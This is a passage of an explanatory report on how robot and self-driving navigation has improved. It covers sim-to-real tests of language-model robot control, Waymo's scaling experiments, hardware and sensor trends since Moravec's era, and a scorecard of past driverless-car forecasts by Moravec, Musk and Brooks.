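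A language model's performance in robot control depends on what other software it can use. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. A walking task requires both choosing where to go and staying upright, and the language model may be responsible only for the first.

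### The same methods on real robots

A program can improve in a simulator by learning to rely on features that real buildings don't have. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2023) tested this by having robots search for household objects in six homes. One method used a single neural network to turn camera images directly into movements. It succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but 23% in the homes.

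Another method first converted the images into a map labelled with the objects in view, then used the map to choose where to go. It scored only slightly higher than the single network in simulation, but succeeded 90% of the time in the homes. The single network probably did worse there because real images look different from simulated ones. Maps of real and simulated homes look much alike, so the part of the second method that chose the route faced almost the same problem in both.

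More recently, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks and real robots. In the simulator, it followed directions successfully about 90% of the time, a higher rate than in Dai and colleagues' test. But it had studied examples from the benchmark's training set and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On a real wheeled robot, it succeeded in nine of 23 navigation and search trials, or 39%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 59%, still far below 90%.

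The real trials used different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the move from simulation to reality. The model also lost both advantages, since it had no examples to study and usually had a 60-minute limit instead of a limit on steps. In a simulator, a robot can try a doorway repeatedly without consequence. Cai and colleagues point out that on a real robot, extra attempts take time, wear out the hardware and may be unsafe.

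Longer tasks were difficult even in simulation. Of the 12 benchmarks that Cai and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra had its lowest success rate on one that requires a robot to reach several destinations in turn. Failures accumulate over such a task, as they did over the Stanford Cart's many moves, and the model also sometimes lost track of its plan and wandered. Allowing it ten times as many steps helped only slightly.

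### How Waymo measured the effect of more training

A benchmark series shows that programs improved, but developers usually changed the algorithm, the data and the amount of training together. A scaling experiment isolates the effects of a program's size and amount of training by training many versions of one program and varying only those two things. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues ran such an experiment at Waymo (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025), using recordings of 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all of it by people.

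The models work much like language models, but they predict movements instead of words. A model receives a map of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds. It then predicts how eight of those road users will move over the next 11 seconds, one small movement at a time.

Baniodeh and colleagues measured error by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the movement that actually happened. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 0.22 if it is 80%.

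They looked for the best use of a given amount of training compute, which is the total number of calculations during training:

1. They fixed a compute budget and trained models of different sizes with it. A larger model needs more calculations for each example, so it had to learn from fewer examples.
2. They plotted the final loss against the size of the model. The loss was high for very small models, which could not learn enough from their examples, and for very large ones, which saw too few. In between was a minimum, which they located by fitting a parabola.
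3. They repeated this for seven budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. In total, they trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.
4. They fitted power laws to the best model size and the best number of examples at each budget.

If C is the compute, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of training examples, the results were

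N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

### What ten times the compute buys

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large (10^0.63) and needs about 2.8 times as many examples (10^0.44). The margins of error on the exponents are 0.08 and 0.06, so the true factors could be 3.5 to 5.1 for size and 2.4 to 3.2 for examples. Training compute is roughly proportional to size times the number of examples, so the product of the two factors should be about ten. It is nearly 12, which is within the margin of error.

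If the 447,000 hours were just enough for one compute budget, a budget ten times as large would require about 1.2 million hours, and one a hundred times as large about 3.4 million. The data required therefore grows more slowly than compute, but it still nearly triples with each tenfold increase in compute.

Driving also seems to need more data than language. At the same compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and learned from correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of data to learn from the unusual moments. The small size is an advantage in a car, where the model has to run quickly on limited hardware.

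The loss itself also fell as compute increased. A pure power law would fall towards zero, but the measured loss curved away from such a line. A power law plus a constant fitted much better:

L(C) = aC^(−k) + L∞,

where a and k are positive constants and L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot reduce. Some of this floor may be real uncertainty, since nobody can predict exactly what another driver will do. But Baniodeh and colleagues think that the limited data, the overlap between training examples and the simplified description of each scene may also contribute. In that case, better data or sensors could lower the floor.

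How much ten times the compute reduces error depends heavily on the exponent k. With no floor, it would halve the error if k were 0.3 but reduce it by only 21% if k were 0.1. At k = 0.1, halving the error would take about 1,000 times the compute. A floor makes the gains smaller. If half of the present error were irreducible and k were 0.3, ten times the compute would cut the total error by a quarter, and no amount of compute could cut it by more than half.

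### From prediction to driving

A model that predicts traffic well does not necessarily drive well. Earlier studies had found that programs with better open-loop scores often did no better in closed-loop tests. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore briefly trained each model further to plan a route for Waymo's car, then let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Other road users either repeated their recorded movements or responded to the car.

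Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths for the car. The program chose one that was close to most of the others, with a small preference for paths that made more progress. The researchers adjusted this preference for each model so that all of them drove about equally assertively. Otherwise, a less assertive model might have had fewer collisions simply because it moved less.

A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute increased, following a curve similar in shape to the one for prediction error. Better predictions went together with better driving while the design stayed the same, which makes this stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons, where the programs differed in design as well as in their scores.

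It is still weak evidence about how fast crash rates would fall. Stopping too long at a junction counted as a failure, just as a collision did. The drives were also only about 30 seconds long, so a model with a 99.9% success rate would still fail once every 8.3 hours of driving. Waymo had chosen the situations to be interesting and varied, so ordinary driving would produce fewer failures.

Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of compute was too narrow to establish that driving failures follow a power law. A slightly curved line can look straight when compute varies by a factor of only a few hundred. Researchers confirmed the corresponding law for language models over a factor of about ten million.

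### Other studies of driving data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* also summarises a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who varied the amount of data instead of compute. They trained models that covered most of the driving task, from perception to planning, on 30,000 hours of driving divided into 23 types of situation. Performance improved with the amount of data, following a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Adding examples of rare situations brought especially large gains.

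Yao and colleagues (2025) also found that results improved with scale at first, but their largest models began to overfit, learning details of the training examples that did not apply to new ones. They used much less compute than Waymo and did not say how much data they had. The models may have overfit because they had too little data for their size, so this result does not contradict Waymo's.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used public data from Waymo to compare two ways of training a driving program. One was to imitate recorded human drivers, and the other was reinforcement learning in a simulator, the method used for the racing drone Swift. Both improved with more scenes, but the gains from imitation nearly stopped after about 20,000 scenes.

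The 20,000 nine-second scenes amount to only 50 hours of driving, and Waymo's experiment used nearly 9,000 times as much. The early plateau therefore probably reflects the small model, the simulator or the choice of scenes, rather than a general limit on what a model can learn from driving data. Jeon and colleagues had removed scenes with traffic lights and overpasses because the simulator could not handle them.

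Reinforcement learning led to far fewer collisions with less data. With at most 10,000 scenes, the program covered 99% of the distance to its goals. That result looks almost perfect, so Jeon and colleagues examined what the programs had learned about the vehicles around them. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a driving program's internal signals, where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If the classifier succeeds, the program must contain that information in some form.

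The programs had learned to ignore distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they often registered the dangerous vehicle too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made the task easier. This suggests that they relied partly on coincidental patterns in the training data, such as nearby traffic showing where the road went. Correcting a wrong prediction inside a program usually made its plan safer, so the late predictions probably contributed to the dangerous plans.

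In all the studies, more data improves driving in simulation, but each further gain requires a larger addition of data. The point at which the gains run out differs between studies and may depend on the model and the choice of situations. Zheng's and Jeon's results suggest that rare situations matter more than the total number of hours. Adding many hours of uneventful driving can raise a program's average score and still leave it unprepared for a near-collision.

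### From compute to calendar time

None of these experiments measures progress per year. They relate performance to compute or data, so the rate over time depends on how fast developers add more of them. Suppose that the error is proportional to C^(−k), without a floor, and that compute doubles every T years. The error halves when compute has grown by a factor of 2^(1/k), which takes

T / k years.

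If compute doubled every year, the error would halve every 3.3 years with a k of 0.3 and every ten years with a k of 0.1. The error would fall exponentially with time only because compute grew exponentially. If developers instead added the same amount of compute every year, total compute would grow linearly. With a k of 0.3, the error would then halve between the end of year one and the end of year ten, and halving it again would take another 90 years.

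Training data would also have to grow. By Waymo's estimate, a program that doubles its compute every year needs about 36% more training examples each year. A fleet that records the same number of miles every year increases its total by 50% in its third year, but by only 33% in its fourth and 11% in its tenth. From the fourth year on, the program would need a larger fleet or another source of data.

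Other road users could be a source of training data. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of the vehicles and people around Waymo's car, then tested how well they predicted the movements of the car itself. Ten miles of data on other road users improved predictions about as much as two or three miles of data on the car's own driving. Each car passes many other drivers, so this could increase the supply of data substantially. But Waymo's own cars and sensors made all of the recordings, so a fleet of fixed size would still collect data at a constant rate.

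## Trends in computers, sensors and batteries

Waymo's scaling experiment tested how much a driving program gains from more computing during training. Hans Moravec, who programmed the Stanford Cart, had earlier argued that robots of the 1970s and 1980s failed mainly because the computers steering them were about a thousand times too slow, and that robots began to succeed in the 1990s because computers became fast enough.

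### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares computers by how many millions of instructions they run per second (MIPS). An instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers. Computing became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI or robotics program still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers had used the savings to buy smaller machines. Most of the prices below come from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998).

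| Period | Typical research computer | Price of roughly 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Supercomputer | $10 million |
| 1970s | Mainframe | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | Minicomputer | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | Workstation | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 |

The price of 1 MIPS fell 10,000-fold in about 25 years, halving every 23 months. Over the same period, research budgets shrank, the number of groups grew, and researchers came to expect a computer of their own. By 1990, 1 MIPS was so cheap that nobody had a reason to buy a slower computer, so further progress brought faster machines instead of lower prices. Robotics programs had 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and 500 by 1998. From 1 MIPS in 1990, that is a doubling every 11 months.

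Robotics groups had little economic reason to rent supercomputers during the flat period. Moravec (2003) notes in *Robots, After All* that a robot's computer could at best replace a driver earning $10 an hour, while a supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour. Many researchers also thought that 1 MIPS was enough. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed existing computers could support human-level intelligence given the right theoretical breakthroughs.

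Moravec based the opposite view on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

A 1-MIPS computer would need nearly 17 minutes to do what the retina does in a second. The estimate is rough because a more efficient program would need fewer instructions, but it would have to be about 1,000 times too high for 1 MIPS to be enough.

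### Why the flat period matters

Moravec argues that the computing power available to robots did not increase 10,000-fold by 1990, so the trouble they still had crossing a room is not strong evidence that something else held them back. This history also serves as a crude experiment, because robots' computing power stayed constant for decades and then rose a thousandfold in ten years. The table combines examples from Moravec's 1998 article and *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

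| Computing | Navigation that worked |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS, 1970s and 1980s | Following a white line, or crossing a cluttered room in about five hours |
| 10 MIPS, early 1990s | Mapping corridors in two dimensions, or following a fixed route by a few hand-picked landmarks |
| 100 MIPS, mid-1990s | Following roads, or exploring office hallways, sometimes for days between failures |
| 1,000 MIPS, about 2000 | Building a detailed three-dimensional map about once a second, enough for a slow walk |

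The timing fits the argument well, although Moravec chose the examples after seeing the results. The 1-MIPS figure also seems sound. An AFCEA article lists the Cart's mainframe at 50 MIPS, but it also describes robot computers of about 1,000 MIPS as roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the old ones. That implies about 1 MIPS for the old computers, so the 50 is probably a mistake.

A bigger complication is that not all robots went through the flat period. Dyna-Vision's *Custom-designed microprocessor systems BVVx* reports that computing power per processor rose tenfold every four to five years for Dickmanns's group in Munich, which means it doubled every 14 to 18 months. Moravec puts early self-driving vans at about 10 MIPS, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) had about 100 by the time its programme ended in 1988.

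These exceptions partly support Moravec, because the vehicles with more computing were the first to drive at useful speeds. Moravec (1984) predicted in *Mobile Robots* that a robot would need about 100 times the computing of a medium-sized mainframe to travel outdoors at a few kilometres per hour. The ALV reached such speeds off-road in 1987. But VaMoRs reached motorway speed the same year, probably with about a tenth of the ALV's computing, because its program checked only a few small parts of each image.

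### Computers on robots and cars since 2000

Faster desktop computers continued the series for a while. *Rise of the Robots*, a later version of Moravec's argument, reports that a few high-end machines with several processors had reached 50,000 MIPS. MIPS has since become a poor measure of a robot's computing power, because most of the work is now multiplication and addition inside neural networks. Chips designed for these operations carry out thousands of them at once.

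Such chips save time and energy by using less precise numbers. An eight-bit number can take only 256 values, which is usually enough for a trained network. A chip can typically do twice as many eight-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the number doubles again with four bits. Manufacturers may double the rating once more by assuming that half of the network's numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. The ratings below come from the manufacturers and leave out this last doubling.

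| Computer | Year | Operations per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson TX2, on the racing drone Swift | 2017 | 1.3 trillion | 16-bit |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, on the AlphaPilot drones | 2018 | 11 trillion | 16-bit |
| The same | 2018 | 32 trillion | 8-bit |
| Tesla's car computer (two chips) | 2019 | 144 trillion | 8-bit |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, for robots | 2022 | 138 trillion | 8-bit |
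| Nvidia Jetson Thor, for robots | 2025 | 517 trillion | 8-bit |

Nvidia advertises Thor as 7.5 times as powerful as Orin. The company divides Thor's 2,070 trillion four-bit operations per second by Orin's 275 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Both rates are for calculations in which the chip skips zeros. At equal precision, the ratio is about 3.7.

The trend also depends on which figures are used. From Xavier to Thor, eight-bit throughput rose 16-fold in seven years, doubling every 21 months. Thor's advertised figure, which counts four-bit operations, gives a doubling time of 14 months. That figure is not directly comparable with the Cart's 1 MIPS, because a four-bit multiplication and a general instruction are different units of work, so the two-billion-fold ratio between them is not a valid measure of progress.

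Part of the recent gain came from using more power. Xavier draws up to 30 watts and Thor up to 130, so operations per watt rose less than fourfold in seven years, doubling every 3.7 years. The extra power use matters little in a car, but a small robot has to run its computer and motors from one battery.

### Lidar

According to Moravec, a laser scanner from the German company Sick cost $5,000 in 2003. It scanned a single plane and measured distances reliably up to a few tens of metres. In 2005, Stanley carried five Sick scanners. Thrun and colleagues report that each took 181 measurements per sweep, 75 times a second, or about 13,600 points per second. In 2007, Stanford's Junior had a rotating lidar with 64 scan lines that covered every direction and measured about a million points per second. The American company Velodyne made this kind of lidar and sold it for about $75,000.

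The Chinese company Hesai priced its ATX lidar for cars at under $200 for 2025. It measures more than a million points per second but covers only about a third of a full circle. Three would cost under $600, compared with $75,000 for the Velodyne, so the price of an all-round view halved about every two and a half years.

Other measures of lidar improved at very different rates. The number of points per second hardly changed between the Velodyne and the ATX. The distance at which lidar can detect a dark object rose from about 50 to 200 metres, doubling every nine years. From the Sick scanner to the ATX, points per second per dollar rose about 1,800-fold, doubling every two years. Each rate is based on only two products, too few to tell whether the growth was exponential. Mass production for Chinese cars probably explains much of the fall in price.

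### Cameras, batteries and motors

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues collected longer records for many technologies. They fitted each one with

Q(t) = Q₀ exp(kt),

where Q₀ is the starting performance, t is the number of years and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693/k. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, give the rates for computing, cameras, batteries and motors below. The other three use the figures above.

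| Measure | Period | k per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% | 9.9 years |
| Lidar, range for dark objects | 2007–2025 | 7.7% | 9 years |
| Cameras, sensitivity | 1987–2008 | 15.6% | 4.4 years |
| Electronic computing, calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 33.0% | 2.1 years |
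| Lidar, points per second per dollar | 2003–2025 | 34% | 2 years |
| Robot computers, eight-bit operations per second | 2018–2025 | 40% | 1.7 years |

Over 20 years, these rates would improve motors about twofold, batteries fourfold, cameras 23-fold and computers more than 700-fold. A robot's computer can therefore improve far more than its running time on a charge.

The fitted lines explain between 84% and 99% of the variation in motors, batteries, cameras and computing on a logarithmic scale. Triulzi and Magee used only record-breaking products and, where the series was long enough, only those after 1976. Since records never fall, almost any steadily improving technology would fit fairly well. The battery trend also seems to have slowed since 2004. Growth of 7% a year would have more than quadrupled energy per kilogram by 2025, but good commercial lithium-ion cells only improved from roughly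 200 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram.

### How typical these rates are

Computing improves unusually fast, and most technologies improve at rates closer to that of batteries. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) gives measured rates of improvement for 28 technologies, ranging from 3% a year for electric motors to 65% for optical communication. Hybrid corn improves by only 1.2 to 2.4% a year.

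Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the comparison to 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of US patents. They could not measure performance for most of these, so they estimated improvement rates from how patents cite one another. A patent is central if many chains of citations pass through it, which suggests that it connects many earlier and later inventions. Among the 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents tended to improve faster, and they used this relation to predict rates for the rest.

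An estimated 83% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% by less than 12.5%. Only 201 are estimated to improve faster than computer chips, and the 20 fastest all involve software. On this evidence, navigation should improve faster where it depends on software than where it depends on motors and batteries.

However, the individual estimates are too inaccurate to predict a rate for navigation. A closely related version of the method gives 12% for batteries, 34% for cameras, 8% for motors and 102% for computing. These estimates are 1.7 to 3.1 times the measured rates, even though the model was trained on these same technologies.

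Singh and colleagues argue that individual products often follow S-curves while the technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially, because new products replace the old ones. They describe the long-run path as a random walk around an exponential. In a random walk, each year's deviation carries over into later years, so a technology that falls behind its trend may not catch up.

### How much navigation each tenfold rise in computing bought

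If computing grows by a factor C while navigation performance improves by a factor G, performance improves by a factor of G raised to the power 1/log₁₀ C for each tenfold rise in computing. For example, if computing grows 100-fold and speed grows ninefold, speed triples for each tenfold rise in computing.

VaMP carried about 60 small processors called transputers. The *Proceedings of the Symposium on Progress in Data Processing and Analysis* give 10 MIPS for one common model. If all 60 ran at that speed, they gave VaMP about 600 times the Cart's computing power, not counting its newer PowerPC processors.

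| Comparison | Computing | Navigation | Gain per tenfold rise in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart to VaMP, speed | 600-fold | 26,000-fold | 39-fold |
| The same, allowing for VaMP's easier task | 600-fold | 52- to 2,600-fold | 4- to 17-fold |
| Robot computers and Waymo's miles per disengagement, 2018–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |

The improvement from added computing looks much smaller in the last row, but Waymo does not publish the power of its own computers, and its disengagement figures depend on where it tests. Faster computers also improve speed more easily than reliability. A computer ten times as fast can let a slow robot drive ten times as fast, but it does not correct a program that fails to detect an obstacle.

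Even accurate figures of this kind could not show that computing caused the gain. If two quantities both grow exponentially, one is always a power of the other, whatever the reason. Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem with production costs. When total production grows exponentially, the data cannot show whether costs fell because of experience or simply over time. More useful evidence comes from cases where hardware changed much more than software, or the reverse.

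### The case for hardware

Several other technologies began to work at about the same computer speeds as navigation did. Good programs for reading printed text appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. In 1992, a speech recognition system at Carnegie Mellon University used a 15-MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of special circuits to handle a vocabulary of several thousand words. An idea specific to navigation could not explain these gains, but statistical learning methods, which spread through all of these fields in the same period, may explain some of them.

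Faster hardware would also have helped the Cart with no change to its program. A 1,000-MIPS computer would have cut the 10 to 15 minutes of processing before each move to less than a second, so the Cart could have moved at roughly walking speed if its camera and motors had kept up. Shadows would not have shifted noticeably between stops, which would have removed one cause of its outdoor failures.

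But the program would still not detect a blank white cardboard tree. If the Cart kept failing about every 15 metres, it would now fail about every 15 seconds. Reliable navigation needed better methods of seeing and mapping as well as faster computing.

### The case for algorithms

Moravec's laboratory made considerable progress even while its computers stayed slow. By 1984, its robot Neptune could cross a cluttered room in under an hour, five times as fast as the Cart had five years earlier. Speed had therefore doubled every two years or slightly more, close to the rate at which computing was getting cheaper. Neptune also navigated by sonar, which was less precise than vision but needed about a tenth of the computation.

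Probabilistic maps brought a more lasting improvement. The Cart's map consisted of separate points, so a few wrong ones could confuse the robot. In the 1980s, Moravec's group began dividing the surroundings into a grid and recording the evidence that each cell was occupied. In the usual version of this method, the program updates a cell after each reading by

new odds = old odds × p/(1 − p),

where p is the probability of an obstacle given that reading alone. Suppose the odds start at 1, or 50%, and three independent readings each suggest an obstacle with a probability of 70%. The odds become (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, or 93%. If a fourth reading points the other way with equal strength, the probability drops only to 84%. One bad reading therefore does little harm, and a robot can use cheap, noisy sensors.

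A three-dimensional grid holds about a thousand times as much information as a flat one and seemed too slow to compute. In 1992, Moravec found shortcuts that cut the computation by a factor of 100. At the time, computers took nearly seven years to become 100 times as fast. Without the shortcuts, the map that ran on 1,000 MIPS would have needed about 100,000 MIPS.

Learning then improved the maps further. Moravec's program projected several camera images onto the grid and compared the colours that each occupied cell received. If a cell contained a real surface, the colours from different views should match. The program adjusted its sensor model to reduce the mismatch, so it could improve without anyone labelling the objects.

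The DARPA desert races give even clearer evidence for the role of algorithms. In the 19 months between them, the estimated mean distance between failures grew 39-fold, while computers whose speed doubled every two years would have become only 1.7 times as fast. Thrun and colleagues fitted Stanley with six computers but used only three to drive and one to record data, leaving two idle. Their statistical test for obstacles removed the need for tilt-measuring equipment costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and it required only two stored measurements per map cell.

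Racing drones improved even when their main computer became weaker. In 2019, the best AlphaPilot drone took twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the course. Three years later, Swift beat champion pilots using a Jetson TX2, which could do about an eighth as many 16-bit operations per second as the Xavier on the AlphaPilot drones. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Swift also had a more agile body, a familiar track and a camera with its own processor for tracking motion.

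### Dividing the credit

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated how much algorithms contributed to progress in fields such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware contributed roughly half to two thirds of the total. None of the six fields was navigation, and Grace warns that easily measured problems may improve faster than others.

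Progress in navigation probably depended more on hardware in the early 1990s, when computers became fast enough to use cameras and maps in real time. The desert races and racing drones suggest that algorithms mattered more after that. Hardware still limited some machines, such as the Mars rovers, which had slow radiation-hardened processors.

Learned perception and control make hardware's contribution harder to isolate, because much of the computing takes place before the robot moves. Swift's small control network needed little power in flight, but a workstation had trained it beforehand. In 1998, Moravec predicted that computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would process the training data and copy the results to many robots. Comparing only onboard computers therefore understates hardware's contribution to drones like Swift and to Waymo's cars, whose driving models also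 improve with training compute.

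## Past forecasts and how they turned out

A dated forecast is a good test of a trend because the forecaster could not adjust it to fit the result. Optimists usually predict that something will happen by a certain year, so they are wrong if it comes late or never. Sceptics tend to predict that it will not happen before a certain year, so they are wrong only if it comes early, and they can be right simply because nobody tried. The size of a forecast's error is therefore often more informative than whether the forecast was wrong.

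Many forecasts' scores also depend on whether a car counts as driverless when a remote worker can advise it. Under the usual definition it does, and a fair test has to apply that definition to optimistic and sceptical forecasts alike.

### Moravec's generations of robots

Hans Moravec argued that robots mainly needed faster computers, and he forecast what those computers would make possible and when. His 1998 book describes four generations of "universal" robots, which would do different jobs by running different programs, much like personal computers.

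| Due | Computing | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,000 MIPS | Lizard | General-purpose movement, perception and handling of objects |
| 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learning from experience |
| 2030 | 3 million MIPS | Monkey | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

Computers fast enough for Moravec's first generation of robots arrived early, but the robots did not appear. High-end desktop machines reached 50,000 MIPS before 2010, about 17 times what he thought the robots needed. Millions of cleaning robots had been sold by then, but each could do only one job.

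Navigation came closest to the forecast timetable. The PR2, which drove 42 kilometres around an office without needing rescue, was ready by 2010, although it was a research machine. Handling objects has taken much longer. In 2026, language models controlling a simulated humanoid were still much worse at handling objects than at navigation.

The second generation of robots that Moravec forecast arrived only in part. By 2022, the racing drone Swift had learned to fly by trial and error, but mostly in a simulator, and it could do nothing else. Moravec had allowed plenty of time for the hardware to improve, so his mistake was probably assuming that general ability would soon follow once computers were fast enough.

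### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

Congress set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. That year, the US Army had no unmanned combat vehicles in regular service. It had bought thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but soldiers steered them by remote control.

Five vehicles finished DARPA's desert race in 2005, which seemed to put the goal within reach ten years early. But they had followed a prescribed route, and a combat vehicle would have to cross unknown ground far more reliably. The effort also lost funding in 2009, when the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, a large Army programme that was to include several unmanned vehicles.

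### Driverless cars by about 2020

In 2016, Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. It stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the technology, in 2022.

Many executives made similar promises. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept a chart of 20 of them since 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that 18 were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true.

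The date the executives forecast was closer than this suggests, since Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The executives were much further off about scale, because most expected cars that people could buy or services that would spread quickly.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before co-founding Aurora, once hoped that driverless cars would be common enough by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. By 2019, he expected them to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years", according to Brooks in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. According to a reader's comment on that article, Urmson also expected small deployments within five years, which was correct. His forecast of tens of thousands of vehicles in the same period was too high. Waymo has the largest American fleet, and its 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles (Popa, 2026: *California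 bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

### Musk's million robotaxis

In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a million self-driving Teslas would be on the road by the middle of 2020, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019). He added that they would not operate as robotaxis everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them (The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs*, 2019). He had already predicted complete autonomy and a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help by 2017, and cars in which people could safely sleep by about 2019.

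Tesla promised one million robotaxis by the end of 2020 but had none by then. It started a service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a Tesla employee in each. By December 2026, it had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is about 0.13% of the number promised for 2020.

Regulation explains little of this delay, because Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017. The cars were not reliable enough, and there was little time to improve them. If the distance between disengagements had been doubling every 20 months in 2019, the rate METR gives for Tesla's supervised system, it would have grown only 1.6-fold in the 14 months before the deadline.

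Tesla's fleet has doubled about every two and a half months since the service began. At that rate it would reach a million cars around the end of 2028. But a company can go from a dozen cars to a thousand by converting cars it already makes and watching them closely, and doing the same with a million would be much harder.

### Brooks's sceptical predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year in which he thought something could happen. The table shows the predictions most relevant to navigation.

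| Event | No earlier than | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | No such lane exists | Right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Borderline |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 by September 2026 | Probably right |
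| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 | Wrong by eight years |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by mid-2026, according to Brooks | Right |

The prediction for 2032 is the clearest miss. Brooks accepts that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one in the prediction, but does not count the prediction as a full miss because remote workers help the cars. Brooks also complains that the cars often choose where to stop and rarely drop passengers right at Brooks's house.

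The objection about remote help has weakened. Brooks writes that robotaxis are believed to need help every few miles. California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show 161,824 stops in which a remote team helped a Waymo, over 33.3 million miles (analysed in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is one every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. Requests could be more frequent than this if the cars also ask for advice without stopping.

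Brooks scored his 50-city prediction early, in mid-2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* counts services with remote help for this prediction, which makes it harder for him to be right. By the same standard, his 2032 prediction would be plainly wrong.

Brooks expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and thought it could not then grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027. But Waymo had already reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Another 2.8-fold increase would take it to 39, so the prediction will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than Brooks expected.

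Brooks's record on Tesla is mixed. In 2019, Brooks correctly predicted that Tesla would have no true robotaxis at the end of 2020. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and was years away from deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. By August, Tesla's cars in Austin appeared to be running without safety monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, entered service there. In their best week, in October, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 driverless miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

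Other sceptics drew conclusions too early. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that sceptics might feel vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. It quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". The order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept driving, and more than 95% of its driverless miles up to June 2026 came after the article.

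### Cruise and the tenfold curve

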